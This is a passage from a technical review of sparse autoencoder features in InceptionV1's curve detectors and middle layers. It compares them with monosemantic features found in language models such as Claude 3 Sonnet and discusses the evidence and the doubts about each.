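The paper does not give the scale of the activations, so the values of λ mean little. It also omits the reconstruction error, the average number of active features and the loss recovered, so readers can't tell whether a typical curve in mixed3b activates three features or thirty, or how much of the layer's activity the features account for. This matters most for claims about what the network contains, because a feature can look clean in pictures even if the autoencoder reconstructs the layer badly.

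The mixed3a autoencoder was trained on activations from only half of its layer's neurons, and the mixed3b autoencoder on activations from only a fifth. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b was the obvious choice for studying curves, because *Branch Specialization* had found all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons there.

### An error in the copied network

The researchers who studied InceptionV1 in 2020 used a version for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Gorton used Lucent, a feature visualisation package that includes a copy of the network for another library, PyTorch. Gorton found that the two versions gave different outputs. The copy had small differences in local response normalisation, a step that divides each neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of nearby channels at the same position.

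InceptionV1 applies this step only near the beginning of the network, but every later layer depends on the result. Gorton reports that the differences significantly changed the model's behaviour. Gorton corrected them and submitted the fix to Lucent's maintainers.

The check was essential because the main result is a comparison with ten specific neurons from 2020. In a slightly different network, a neuron's preferred orientation could have been different, and a feature could then have appeared to fill a gap that the original network did not have. Anyone comparing InceptionV1 results from different papers has the same reason to check which copy of the network each paper used. Bozoukov later used Lucent to visualise features from the middle layers but doesn't mention the correction.

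### A brightness gradient and two boundaries

For each layer, Gorton shows one feature beside the neuron most involved in representing it, with a feature visualisation and photographs from across the activation range for both. One example is conv2d1/f/196, which responds fairly consistently to brightness gradients, where an image gets gradually lighter in one direction. The neuron most involved is conv2d1/n/44, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise in 2020. The autoencoder divides this neuron's activity among features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors.

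Mixed3a, two layers later, has neurons that respond to brightness gradients, which is some evidence that the network uses the brightness feature. It is less clear that conv2d1/n/44 is polysemantic in the same sense as a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Gradients, colour contrasts and edges all involve a change from one side of a small patch to the other, so the neuron might respond to almost any kind of change, and the autoencoder might have split one broad category into narrower ones. The narrower features would still make circuits easier to trace, but they would not be evidence that the neuron combines unrelated things.

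The neuron mixed3b/n/376 responds to boundaries between objects, and more strongly when one side has fur. Gorton reports that it appears to split into a generic boundary detector, mixed3b/f/95, and a detector for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation.

These two features could reflect a distinction that later layers use, since an outline with fur on one side is good evidence of an animal. But an L1 penalty could also have produced them from two properties that often occur together, as in the earlier example of curves and spokes.

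The photographs can't settle this because they show only what is present when a feature fires. In July 2024, researchers at Anthropic distinguished a feature's specificity, the probability that a concept is present when the feature fires, from its sensitivity, the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. They found specificity much easier to measure in language models, and the same is true of f/95. Measuring its sensitivity would require collecting images of boundaries first, including furry ones, and then checking how often it fired. If it didn't fire for the furry ones, "generic boundary detector" would be the wrong description.

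### New curve detectors

Curves allow a better test because researchers can draw them at known orientations. Gorton reused the drawn curves from *Curve Detectors*, varied their orientation and radius, and measured the responses of both neurons and SAE features. Some features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly to orientations between the neurons' peaks, filling several of the gaps in the radial tuning curve.

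The autoencoder learned these features from photographs, so the drawings were an independent check. A feature for wheels or bowls could look like a curve detector in photographs but should respond less to a bare line. The drawings also measure sensitivity, at least for simple curves, because every drawing contains a curve whether or not the feature fires.

The paper shows only some of the new detectors and doesn't report how many there are in total, how many of the 768 features respond to curves, or whether any gaps remain. The claim that the autoencoder found curve detectors in some of the gaps doesn't depend on these details, but without them we can't tell whether the completed family has 12 members or 40. Knowing the number would help in studying why the family is that size.

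### Whether the autoencoder was only interpolating

A sceptic could suggest that the new features are just blends of the ten known neurons. A curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations weakly excites both, and the autoencoder might have learned a separate feature for that combination.

This can't be the whole explanation for a wide gap. Suppose two neighbouring neurons prefer orientations 60 degrees apart, and each has a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of 18 degrees. (At 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, the neuron's response would then be about 4% of its peak, which roughly fits 3b:379.) The activations of the two neurons would be:

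| Curve | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| At the first neuron's orientation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Halfway between | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At the second neuron's orientation | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No choice of encoder weights makes an SAE feature respond most strongly to the halfway curve. If the feature's weights on the two neurons are w_1 and w_2, its weighted sum for that curve is 0.25 × (w_1 + w_2). If w_1 + w_2 is positive, the larger weight is at least half the total, so the preferred curve of the neuron with that weight gives a higher sum. If w_1 + w_2 is zero or negative, an image that excites neither neuron gives a sum at least as high.

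A feature that peaks in the middle of such a gap must therefore use other neurons. The double curve neurons, which help to fill the gaps, are likely candidates. The branch also contains neurons for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Although the list of neurons recognised as curve detectors had gaps, the layer as a whole could distinguish curves at the missing orientations.

The argument depends on the width of the gap. If the two neurons were only 30 degrees apart, their responses would add up to a single peak midway between them, and an autoencoder could make a new "detector" from them alone. Features in the smaller gaps may well have arisen this way.

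### Separate detectors or a divided continuum

The layer can therefore distinguish the missing orientations, but it might not have a separate feature for each one. Orientation might be a continuous variable, and the autoencoder's training might have determined how many features it was divided into.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows how this can happen in a simple case. The researchers trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle in two dimensions. The circle has no special points or separate features, but the autoencoders could slightly reduce their loss by covering it with more features, each active on a smaller arc.

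Some geometry explains why the reduction is slight. Suppose K features of length one point in evenly spaced directions around the circle. A point in one of these directions needs an activation of 1. A point halfway between two of them needs both features, and to reconstruct it exactly their activations must add up to

1 / cos(180°/K)

This is 1.41 for four features, 1.08 for eight, 1.02 for 16 and 1.005 for 32. Each doubling lowers the penalty at the halfway points, but the reduction soon becomes tiny. An autoencoder with spare features could keep adding them, while one with many other things to represent would stop earlier.

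A plot of these features' responses around the circle would look much like the plot for the completed family of curve detectors, with every direction covered. We would expect an autoencoder trained on a continuous variable to produce a complete set like this, so finding one does not show that the network has that many separate curve features.

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah discusses how to tell a continuous feature from a collection of one-dimensional features. Any point on a continuous feature can be treated as a direction with a fixed meaning, so a researcher who looks for one particular value will find it. In a continuous feature, though, none of these directions is special. Olah suggests looking for continuity between known values. For example, if a language model represents midnight on Tuesday as between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it represents time continuously.

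For curves, this means that a gap-filling feature could be real without being a separate unit of the network. A curve at 20 degrees would produce the direction that the autoencoder found, but a curve at 21 degrees would produce a slightly different direction that could equally be called a feature. Gorton wrote later in 2024 that there was evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous curve or surface in activation space.

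Training more autoencoders would help decide between these accounts. If there are separate detectors, autoencoders with different random starting weights should keep finding them at the same orientations, and larger autoencoders should not add many more. If orientation is continuous, the features' orientations should vary between runs, and larger autoencoders should keep adding features. The 2024 paper on early vision doesn't report this comparison for the gap-filling features.

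The weights into mixed4a could show whether the network uses the missing orientations. If the large circle detector there uses a gap-filling orientation, its weights from that feature's direction should be positive along the corresponding part of the circle. Positive weights would be expected whether orientation was continuous or divided into separate features, so they would not show that the features are separate. Gorton relied mainly on photographs, feature visualisations and drawings, and the paper reports neither weights to the next layer nor the effect of removing a feature.

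### The double curve neuron

The clearest example of a neuron that splits into several features is mixed3b/n/359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. Olah and colleagues identified it as a double curve detector in 2020, and Gorton considered it a natural candidate for superposition. The sparse autoencoder divides its activity mainly among three features. Two are single curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third still responds to both.

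Gorton suspected that the third feature resulted from a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. As λ increased, the largest activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single curve features rose.

The rise in the single features rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the double feature fell only because a higher L1 penalty shrinks activations in general. Such shrinkage would have reduced the single features too.

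The result also counts against another way the autoencoder could have created the double feature. The two curves might often occur together, for example on opposite sides of a round object, and the penalty might have favoured using one feature for both. Raising λ should then have strengthened that preference, and the double feature's activation should have fallen less than those of the single features.

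It is harder to conclude that the network has no double curve feature. In a made-up layer of three neurons, suppose a left curve produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and a right curve produces (1, 0, 1). The first neuron responds to both curves, like n/359, and each of the other two responds to only one. An autoencoder with directions of length one can represent these activations without error in two ways.

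| Directions learned | Active features for one curve | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| One for each curve: (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0.707, 0, 0.707) | One | 1.414 |
| One shared, two for the differences: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Two | 2 |

The first description incurs a smaller penalty, so a higher λ pushes the autoencoder towards it. The shared feature shrinks and the single curve features grow, as Gorton observed. This calculation doesn't depend on how the network uses the neurons. If the next layer uses left and right curves separately, the shared feature is a leftover from incomplete training or too weak a penalty. If the next layer also uses the first neuron alone, as a signal that one of the two curves is present, the shared feature is real and a higher λ has removed it from the description. Both possibilities predict the same trend, so the sweep shows only which description gives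 the lower loss.

The comparison also has practical limits. The paper describes three autoencoders, the default and two with higher penalties, and does not report repeated runs at the same λ. Gorton also had to match each feature with its counterpart in the other autoencoders. A feature's largest activation may depend on a single unusual image, so it would be useful to know how often the double feature fired and how much it contributed to the reconstruction on average.

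Showing the network drawn left and right curves could be a better test. If the double feature always fires together with the correct single feature, it probably represents what the two single features have in common. If it sometimes fires alone, the images that cause this might reveal something the single features miss. Finding out whether later neurons treat the two curves alike would again require the weights to mixed4a.

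Even with these doubts, n/359 is stronger evidence for the method than the boundary neuron, because it responds to curves at two very different orientations, and neither kind of curve is obviously a special case of the other. The autoencoder also separated the two without receiving any information about orientation, and researchers had described the same distinction four years earlier.

### Features spread across branches

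The leftover double feature might also exist because the default autoencoder for mixed3b was trained only on the 5×5 branch. In the example above, suppose the first neuron belongs to the 5×5 branch and the other two belong to the 3×3 branch. The autoencoder would then receive an activation of 1 for both curves. It could only learn a double feature, whatever the value of λ, because the information that separates the curves would be in the 3×3 branch. The single curve features show that the 5×5 branch of the real network contains at least some of this information, but neurons in other branches could make the separation cleaner.

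Gorton calls this arrangement cross-branch superposition. In the autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, the share of a feature's direction that lay on neurons in the 5×5 branch, ignoring negative weights, ranged from almost zero to about 80%. Gorton found no obvious cutoff between concentrated and spread-out features.

The features with the largest shares in the 5×5 branch tended to be curve detectors. This agrees with *Branch Specialization*, which found that all 30 neurons recognised as curve-related were in that branch. However, the curve features also use neurons in other branches, and researchers had presumably labelled those neurons as something else or left them unlabelled.

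The percentages should be compared with a baseline, because the 5×5 branch has 20% of the layer's neurons. A feature with equal weights on every neuron would have 20% of its total weight in that branch. But if the measure compares Euclidean lengths, the same feature would score √0.2, or about 45%. Gorton refers to a norm but doesn't give the formula. A score of 80% is well above the baseline in either case, but a score of 45% could mean that a feature is weighted toward the branch or that it is spread evenly across the layer.

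The new curve detectors responded selectively to drawings even though the autoencoder was trained on only one branch, so cross-branch superposition gives little reason to doubt them. Cross-branch superposition matters more for features that appear to have two meanings, because neurons in the other branches might separate those meanings.

Training on the whole layer did not neatly sort the features into families either. In a later study, Gorton plotted the feature directions from a whole-layer autoencoder with UMAP, a method that tries to place similar items near one another in two dimensions. The plot showed meaningful structure within some families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less distinct than with the group crosscoder, the method that compares features under rotation and reflection. An ordinary autoencoder has no information about which images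 are rotated copies of one another, so it can learn the members of a family without making clear that they belong together.

### The last layer

Gorton also trained autoencoders on later layers. In preliminary results, the features of mixed4e were spread across branches much like those of mixed3b. In mixed5b, the last layer before the network computes its class scores, a small fraction of features were heavily concentrated in the 5×5 branch, while most were more spread out. Gorton suggested that the concentrated features might reveal a specialisation that superposition had hidden from researchers looking at neurons, but left working out what they represent for future work.

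A separate 2024 blog post by Gorton used sparse autoencoders to examine mixed5b, a late layer, in more detail. According to Bozoukov's summary, it recovered interpretable features from polysemantic neurons in mixed5b and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b.

Mixed5b is also a good place to test whether SAE features matter to the network's output, because only averaging and a weighted sum separate it from the class scores. If d_i is the direction of feature i and u_c is the list of weights for class c, the feature adds

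(average of f_i over the 49 positions) × (u_c · d_i)

to that class's score. No later ReLU complicates the calculation, so apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error and a constant, these contributions add up exactly to the score. Someone could check whether a feature that appears to detect floppy ears raises the scores of breeds with floppy ears and by how much. In mixed3b, the effect of a curve feature on the final answer passes through seven more layers, and no comparably simple formula exists.

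The calculation could reveal that a feature that looks convincing in photographs has almost no influence on any class. It would not show that the network treats the feature as a unit, because it would be equally exact for any direction a researcher chose, including a mixture of two features.

### Branches in the middle layers

Bozoukov took up Gorton's question about branches in a paper for a workshop at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. The study independently extends the method to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, which the work on early vision had left out. It doesn't repeat the experiments on gaps between curve detectors.

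Bozoukov used TopK autoencoders with an expansion factor of 16 and 32 active features at each position. For mixed4b and mixed4c, which have 512 neurons each, that gives 8,192 features per layer. The encoder and decoder shared weights to reduce the number of dead features. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion vectors from a whole layer, then looked at which branch contributed most to particular features.

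Bozoukov's autoencoders were also trained on a narrower selection of positions than Gorton's. Gorton favoured positions with large activations, but Bozoukov used only the ten vectors with the largest norms in each image. The grid in these layers is 14 by 14, so the other 186 positions were never sampled. These ten positions probably cluster around the most prominent object, which in ImageNet is often an animal, so the sample may exaggerate how much of a layer concerns animals.

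In the examples, what the 5×5 branch contributes to changes gradually with depth:

| Layer | Features Bozoukov associates with the 5×5 branch |
|---|---|
| mixed4a | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | Animals in particular poses or positions |
| mixed4c | A mixture of poses, positions and more general animal features |
| mixed4d and mixed4e | Particular species, especially dog breeds |

The result for mixed4a matches what *Branch Specialization* suggested about that layer. Bozoukov also found that colour features in mixed4d drew heavily on the 1×1 branch, which makes sense because identifying a colour does not require comparing positions.

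The strength of the specialisation again depends on the missing baseline. Bozoukov treats one feature in mixed4c as specialised because about 40% of its norm comes from the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5%. If the 40% is a share of the total weight or of the squared length, it is more than three times what an even spread would give. But if it is a ratio of ordinary lengths, an even spread would give about 35%, and this feature would be barely specialised. The same uncertainty affects the animal-part features in mixed4d, most of which score between 0.4 and 0.6. Plots for the other branches would help, especially for the 3×3 branch, which has half of mixed4c's neurons.

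Bozoukov also describes a circuit across three layers. Two features in mixed4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, lead to a feature in mixed4c. That feature leads to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found among neurons in 2020.

The evidence for the new circuit is less direct than that of Olah and colleagues, who examined the weights between neurons. To find a connection, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature, looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the feature with the most similar direction. Removing a whole vector also removes every other feature active at that position, so one of those may have caused the change in the next layer. Subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution,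 f_i d_i, would be a more specific test.

It is also unclear what the middle feature detects. Bozoukov describes it in one place as detecting animals' faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the image. Both descriptions could be partly correct, but they imply different roles in the circuit. Bozoukov acknowledges that feature visualisations in these layers are often abstract and hard to interpret, and uses photographs to make sense of them. But photographs of animals rarely vary the face while keeping its position fixed, so they are a poor way to choose between the two descriptions.

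Bozoukov offers UMAP plots of the features associated with the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c as further evidence that neighbouring layers specialise in similar ways. In both plots, the animal features form a ring around the others. UMAP mostly preserves which items are close together but can distort larger shapes, so two similar rings do not show that the layers arrange these features in the same way. Comparing the activations of matched features on the same photographs would test this.

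## Curve features compared with the monosemantic features of language models

Sparse autoencoders had produced interpretable features in language models before Gorton tried them on InceptionV1. Researchers know in great detail what activates a curve detector, but they know less about the effects of switching one on or off than they do for features in language models.

### Ratings in a one-layer transformer

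Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's activation vector separately. "Neurons" in a language model usually refers to the units of its MLP layers.

Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. The MLP layer had 512 neurons, close to the 480 in mixed3b. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens and the autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed one dictionary of 4,096 features, which recovered 79% of the loss.

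Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated features and neurons without being told which was which. Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals across 162 features and neurons, using examples from the whole range of activation. The score depended on how specific the explanation was, how confident Jermyn felt about it, and whether it fitted both the examples and the unit's effect on the next token. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis.

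A single rater who knows the subject well might sometimes recognise a feature by its tidy examples, so the blinding may not have been perfect. But features also did better in an automated test. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from some examples, then used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. When Claude used the explanations to judge which tokens a unit made more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, many of the explanations must have been incomplete or wrong.

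### The Arabic-script feature

To test particular descriptions more strictly, Bricken and colleagues chose four features whose subject a computer can recognise. The best known responds to Arabic script. They gave each token s the score

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

which compares the token's probability in Arabic script with its probability in the whole dataset. A comma that is equally common in both would score 0. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that appears nowhere else is about 770 times as common there as in the dataset as a whole, and would score about 6.6 with natural logarithms.

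Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. Only 0.13% of all tokens are in Arabic script, so even 25% is nearly 200 times what a random choice of tokens would give. The feature therefore fires on at most 0.16% of tokens (0.13% divided by 0.81). The curve neuron 3b:379 fires about 70 times as often.

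The feature also misses some Arabic. It didn't fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When a character spans two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second.

Like the missing curve detectors, the Arabic script feature is almost impossible to find by examining neurons one at a time. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found it in only one example. The neuron whose activations best match those of the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

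The table shows how closely each of the four features matched its proxy, a computed estimate of whether the text belonged to the right category. It also shows each feature's best match in a second transformer trained from different random weights.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with closest feature in second transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
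| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (data encoded as text) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A low correlation with the proxy can come from a flaw in the proxy rather than in the feature. The base64 proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The DNA proxy rejects sequences with spaces, although the DNA feature correctly fires on them.

### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is an unusually simple language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small models with several layers. They worked mainly on the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Its axes are not neurons, and there is little reason to expect any single axis to be meaningful.

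They used an automated score much like the one above, with 150 features from each method. On average, SAE features scored higher than the stream's own axes, random directions and principal components. They also outscored independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, but only in the early layers. By layer 4 the two were about equal, and in the final layer the autoencoder had hardly any advantage. The researchers suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scoring model wasn't given. Scores also varied widely. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

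In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, leaving about 12 million in use.

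One of these features fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and also on pictures of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text, so the link between the words and the pictures must come from Claude itself.

Like Gorton's drawn curves, the pictures test a feature on a kind of input that its autoencoder had never received. An autoencoder that had learned only patterns of wording probably wouldn't respond to a photograph of the bridge. However, Templeton and colleagues chose this feature and three others for detailed study because they had straightforward interpretations, so these examples can't show how common it is for features to respond to the same thing in words and pictures.

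### Neurons before any autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders had much more to add in language models, because researchers understood far fewer of the neurons. In InceptionV1, researchers could already explain perhaps 80% of early vision, and Gorton's new curve detectors filled gaps in a known family.

Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model had similar results. In that model, 4% of the features could each be accounted for by one neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons, while the remaining 92% were each spread across more neurons.

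The 80% figure isn't on the same scale as Jermyn's ratings, though. It was a research group's estimate of its own understanding, and a blind rater might have been less generous. Some researchers have since argued that language-model neurons are easier to interpret than these comparisons suggest.

If the difference is real, it may be because curves are common and Arabic script is rare. In the toy models, common features tended to get their own neurons, while rare features tended to share neurons. A curve neuron that fires at 11% of positions should therefore be easier to interpret than any neuron that helps represent Arabic.

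Bricken and colleagues describe how neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, predicts which of four equally common tokens comes next. If the neuron fires only for the first token, the other three are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the tokens, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers also found polysemantic neurons in real transformers when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time.

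This could explain some polysemantic neurons in either kind of model, but it doesn't explain why InceptionV1 has fewer, because image classifiers and language models learn from the same type of loss.

### Drawn curves and text proxies

Researchers choose the orientation and radius of a drawn curve, so they can plot a curve detector's response against both. The Arabic proxy is cruder because it records only whether a token belongs to the script. But it works on ordinary text, so Bricken and colleagues could apply it to 40 million tokens and measure specificity (how often Arabic is present when the feature fires) as well as sensitivity, whereas tests with drawn curves measure only sensitivity.

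The evidence of specificity is much better for the Arabic feature than for any curve detector. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted the firings of 3b:379 by their strength, 55% of the total came from labelled curves. For the Arabic feature, 81% of firings were on Arabic even without weighting that favours strong activations. Some of the gap is probably due to errors in the curve labels, whereas a computer can identify Arabic characters with certainty.

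Both kinds of unit become less specific as their activations weaken. For curves, this is roughly as expected, since the response falls off gradually on either side of the preferred orientation. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, which might be a similar effect, but there is no agreed scale for how closely another landmark is related to the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues therefore can't say whether these weak responses are meaningful. They might reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the bridge is present, or a real response to related ideas. They could also come from interference between overlapping directions, errors in the autoencoder, or a slightly wrong description of the feature. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature for how well they fit its description. It judged the strong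 ones highly consistent, but the ratings can't show which of these explanations apply to the weak ones.

Sensitivity is harder to measure when no proxy exists. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. Most features in a large dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B scored well on this test. But of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth.

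Human raters checked whether the new texts were similar enough to the original examples. Of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, they judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that had activated it. So at least some features that look clean miss many of the cases they appear to cover.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of sparse autoencoder, so training a bigger autoencoder to find more curve features may produce less sensitive ones. Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired often enough and still responded to shortened examples. This excluded 79% of features in the widest dictionaries, so the trend may not hold for rarer features. A similar test would be easy to run on Gorton's features using drawn curves, since nobody would need to judge whether two drawings were alike.

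### Evidence about causes and effects

The language-model work gives much stronger evidence of how a feature affects the output. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that followed. When they held features at high values, the model produced text that matched the features' descriptions.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude that fires on many kinds of code error in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Setting the feature to a high value made Claude produce a false error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

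Such interventions can push a feature well outside its normal range. In the best-known case, researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature's direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

Setting a feature to zero is a gentler test. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and measured which features made it more likely to say John feels sad rather than happy. The two most important were a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Two of the most active features responded only to the word "alone" and to "be" in "want to be", and they mattered less, so a feature can evidently be strongly active without contributing much to the answer.

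Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a small set of features could account for a particular behaviour. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They changed the name, recorded the feature activations, and copied some of them into the model as it processed the original sentence. They had to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to shift the prediction by a given amount. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so having a large set of directions doesn't alone explain the result.

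Gorton's paper has nothing comparable for curve features, but the older research on curve neurons better explains how the network produces their responses. Researchers traced the weights back to lines and edges and wrote a working version of the neurons by hand. Cunningham and colleagues traced a feature for closing parentheses back to features in earlier layers, but they didn't rebuild it from scratch.

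### Orientations and feature splitting

Features come in groups in both kinds of model. The curve detectors differ mainly in orientation, so researchers could have predicted what a missing detector would respond to before Gorton found one.

Language-model features more often form groups by splitting as the dictionary grows. In Claude, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The new features are more specific than the old one, whereas a curve detector at 40 degrees is no more specific than one at 20. Splitting doesn't always follow a hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues traced features for mathematical and scientific text through three dictionaries and found that some merged as others split.

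Some language features do vary along more than one property. One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries contains over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. These might form a grid, with the word along one axis and the subject along the other. The researchers considered whether the L1 penalty had created them by merging separate features for the word and the subject, as in the earlier example of curves with spokes. They thought the model probably used some of the combinations, because a feature for "the" in physics can predict the next noun more sharply than separate features for "the" and physics.

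Researchers need a list of expected features to find gaps when the features don't vary along an axis like orientation. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. The missing boroughs were probably mentioned too rarely. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a word once the word's frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of live features.

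This rule may not apply directly to images, but it suggests that rarity is unlikely to explain gaps among curve features. Gorton's dictionary for mixed3b has 768 features, and a typical curve neuron responds far more often than one time in 768, or about 0.13% of the time.

### Recurrence in separately trained models

To measure how often the same features recur, Bricken and colleagues matched each feature in their main dictionary to the feature in a second transformer with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They trained a new autoencoder on the second transformer, so the matching features recurred even though both the transformer and the autoencoder had changed.

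The two transformers had the same design and training dataset, so finding similar features in both shows only a limited form of recurrence, although the similarity was better measured than it was for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in networks with quite different designs, but they relied on their own judgement that the neurons were alike and gave no correlations.

Two features can have similar activations but different effects. The Arabic features in the two transformers had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in their effects on the whole vocabulary. Both features raised the probability of Arabic tokens, and their effects differed mostly on tokens that were already very unlikely.

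A feature can also recur without anyone being able to understand it. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the features hardly ever fired, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. The direction appeared again with different random seeds, so Nanda concluded that it was probably a real property of the model, but could not work out what it meant.

### Unequal conditions

The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can use them to decide whether sparse autoencoders work better on images or on text.

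| Study | Layer | Features | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton, mixed3b | One branch of the fifth of 12 layers | 768 | Selected examples and drawn curves |
| Bricken and colleagues | The only MLP layer | 4,096 | Blind ratings, text proxies and interventions |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Residual stream, several layers | Mostly about twice the length of the vector | Automated scores and interventions |
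| Templeton and colleagues | Middle of the residual stream | 1 million to 34 million | Automated ratings and interventions |

Gorton trained on only 12 million different vectors, while Bricken and colleagues drew 8 billion from a large body of text and found that more data seemed to make the features sharper. Gorton's dictionary may therefore have been less well trained, although a layer that detects edges and curves probably needs less varied data than one that has to handle DNA and Hebrew.

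How easily a feature can be studied also depends on its layer. The features in the middle of Claude are more abstract than curves, so researchers can't test them with simple drawings or trace them back to the input as easily. In the one-layer transformer, almost nothing separates a feature from the output, so its effects are much easier to calculate than those of a curve feature in mixed3b.

All the researchers chose convenient features for their most detailed tests. The language-model researchers also rated random samples of features, but Gorton didn't, and Bozoukov left automated interpretability for future work.

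The ratings may be missing partly because of the effort involved. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons and spent months. But they say they understood the basics at first glance, so roughly rating many features would have taken far less work per feature.

### Doubts about the language-model results

Since 2025, researchers have questioned whether these features are as informative as they look. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, considers their recoverability (roughly, whether the method finds the network's real features), interpretability and utility.

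*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from a random network score as well as those from a trained one. If so, a high score can't show that the autoencoder found something the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

Bricken and colleagues had tried a version of this control in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that the trained model had a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

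These results may be compatible. The explanation "fires on the word 'file'" would get an excellent automated score because another model can use it to predict the feature's activations almost perfectly, but a person would notice that the feature is trivial. Scores based on activations also ignore a feature's effects on the output, which are better evidence that the network uses it.

Gorton's paper doesn't test an autoencoder on a random network. The result would probably depend on the layer. Even random filters preserve much of a photograph's structure, so an autoencoder might find edges in the first layer of an untrained InceptionV1. Curve detectors that work across many radii and colours seem less likely to appear by chance. A direct test would be to shuffle InceptionV1's weights, train the same autoencoder on mixed3b and repeat the drawn-curve experiment. The trained weights already show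 that the network learned to build the original ten curve neurons, but nobody has traced the new features through the weights in the same detail.

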